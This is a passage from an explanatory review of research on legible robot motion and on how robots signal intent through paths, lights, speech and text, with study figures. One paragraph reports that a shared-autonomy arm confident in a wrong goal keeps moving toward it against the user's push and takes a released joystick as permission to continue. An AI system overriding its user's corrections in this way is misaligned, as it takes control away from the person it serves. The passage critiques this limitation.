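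Twenty people tried the simulation, which stopped halfway through each trial to ask two questions. With ordinary assistance, people thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials and correctly named the goal it had inferred in 54%. Both figures rose to 96% with a medium weight on legibility and 99% with a high one. But users already knew which object they wanted, so anyone who assumed that the robot had understood them would have named its inferred goal correctly whenever it had. The results also don't show whether the figures rose because the robot signaled its goal more clearly or because it inferred the user's goal better, since it may have learned more from how users reacted to its movements.

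A higher weight raised ratings of how intuitive the robot was from 6.70 to 8.35 out of 10, but ratings of collaboration stayed at about 7, and some people found the robot "overly assertive".

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. People applied 27% less force to the joystick on average, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). These averages imply that total effort per trial fell by about 18%. That reduction is probably worth an extra second to someone who finds a joystick tiring.

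If the robot's model of the user is wrong, the robot can misinterpret the joystick input and then clearly signal the wrong goal. Suppose a user steers around a cup to reach a tissue behind it. If the robot's model is based on people heading straight for what they want, the robot may infer that the user wants something off to the side. A legible movement toward that object should at least show the user the mistake sooner than an ambiguous one would.

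Correcting the robot may be harder. If the user's share of control has fallen to 20% and they push directly away from the wrong object at full speed, the arm still moves toward it at 60% of full speed. Their push should also lower the robot's confidence and so restore their share, but even with a 60% share, they can make the arm retreat at only 20% of full speed because the robot is still pulling the other way. A user who lets go in frustration hands over full control, because the robot treats a released joystick as permission to continue. The researchers did not test cases where the robot was confident but wrong, and they acknowledge that legible assistance with this much control could make a wrong belief harder to ignore.

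### Estimating whether the person has understood

A robot can also use people's reactions to check whether its signal has worked. In *I Need to Pass Through!* (Fujioka, Liu and Kanda, 2024), a robot approaching someone in a narrow aisle estimates from their reactions how well they understand that it is trying to pass, then chooses how to move based on that estimate. The adaptive-side controller in the hallway studies changed which side it signalled when the pedestrian moved, but it did not estimate whether the pedestrian had understood.

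A robot can use a person's reaction as evidence of whether they understood it. Suppose 80% of people who understand the robot step aside within a second, as do 30% of those who don't, because they were moving that way anyway. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that a person has understood, it should raise this to 0.73 if they step aside within a second and lower it to 0.22 if they don't. The lower probability gives the robot reason to signal more strongly, wait or try something else. If people stepped aside just as often without understanding, the robot could not learn from their reaction whether they had understood.

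Fujioka and colleagues tested their humanoid robot for six days in a shop with aisles 75 centimetres wide. It passed customers in 73.1% of encounters, compared with 16.7% when it approached and then waited for them to make room. The test involved 50 customers, and the percentages fit 19 of 26 people and 4 of 24, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But customers may make way because they understand the robot or because it keeps coming. We can't tell which from the passing rate alone, just as we couldn't from clearance in the hallway.

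With repeated encounters, the robot can learn what its signals mean to one particular person. In Christie and Losey (2023), in *LIMIT*, an interface knows something the user needs, such as where they left their phone, and conveys it through lights, sounds or touch. Unlike an observer model trained beforehand on other people's guesses, it starts with no idea of how the user will respond. It learns to choose signals that maximize

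uncertainty about the user's action − uncertainty about that action once the phone's location is known

The result is high if the user acts differently for different locations. To increase it, one neural network learns to predict the user's actions from the signals, and another learns to recover the location from those predicted actions. The interface adjusts its signals to make the location easier to recover. Users did better with this interface than with the alternatives in an online study of 37 people and an in-person study of 11.

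A user can score well on this measure by being consistently wrong. If the phone is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a user who always walks to the wrong side scores one bit, the same as a user who always walks to the correct side. Christie and Losey rely on users to learn too, since users want to find the phone. The first signals can also look random, so Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024), in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, push the interface toward patterns that most people would expect, such as similar signals for similar messages and opposite signals for opposite ones. Their study with 15 people suggests that this helps. This kind of learning suits a user who returns every day better than a pedestrian who passes once.

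### When a light or a word is better

In some scenes, no change in the robot's path will make its goal clear. The target may stand between two other objects, or the detour meant to signal the goal may lie along the person's line of sight, where it is hard to see. If the person's reaction shows that they have not understood, the robot may do better to switch on a light or speak than to exaggerate its motion further.

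In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared such signals on a four-legged robot. They showed 210 people ten short videos each and asked them to choose from six answers what the robot would do next. The robot's path stayed the same within each scene, and only the signal changed.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or bowing | 44% |
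| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

Speech and text had a large advantage because they stated the answer, such as "turning left". The researchers also enlarged the robot's display in the videos. The body movements were gestures that nobody had optimized for legibility, so the 44% does not measure how well a legible path would do. Adding another signal to text or speech did not make people more accurate. Cohen and colleagues point out that words have drawbacks in real places, where people may speak another language, stand at the wrong angle to read a display or fail to hear over the noise.

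People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood. Without a signal they did no better than guessing, yet rated their confidence at about 4.7 out of 7. Body movement made them much more accurate but slightly less confident, at 4.2. A robot that takes a lack of hesitation as a sign of understanding could therefore badly misjudge whether people have understood it.

Warehouse workers seem to prefer explicit signals. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper drew on interviews, role play and trials with Amazon's cart-moving robots. Workers asked for blinkers when a robot's intention was ambiguous, signs showing its destination, and sounds at blind corners. They wanted the movement itself to be consistent, and nobody suggested exaggerating it. People rarely ask for something they have not seen, so legible motion might still work there. But a robot that swerves to make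 its goal clear may strike these workers as erratic.

Signaling with lights also requires an observer model. Fraune and Knepper found that some workers did not realize that a robot's LED strips were turn signals, and one suggested adding "a real turn signal". Designers can avoid some of this confusion by copying a familiar convention or by training people. Displays also compete for attention. *Legible Shared Autonomy* uses motion partly because a user steering a robot arm would have to look away from it to read a screen.

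Speech is most useful when the person needs to know more than the robot's goal. *CoRI* (2025) deals with robots that move in contact with someone's body. Its questionnaire covers whether the robot's words conveyed its intention, described everything notable about its motion, and made clear what the person should do. A robot can help convey its intention by curving its path, but it cannot easily use the path to tell someone to lift their arm.

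Robots can also combine movement with an explicit signal. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) treats movement as a form of communication that the robot plans together with explicit messages. In *Evaluating the impact of time to collision constraint and head gaze*, people passing a humanoid robot in a narrow corridor found it significantly more usable only when it both changed its path and glanced at them. They could tell from the glance that the robot had noticed them, which may be unclear from a change of path alone.
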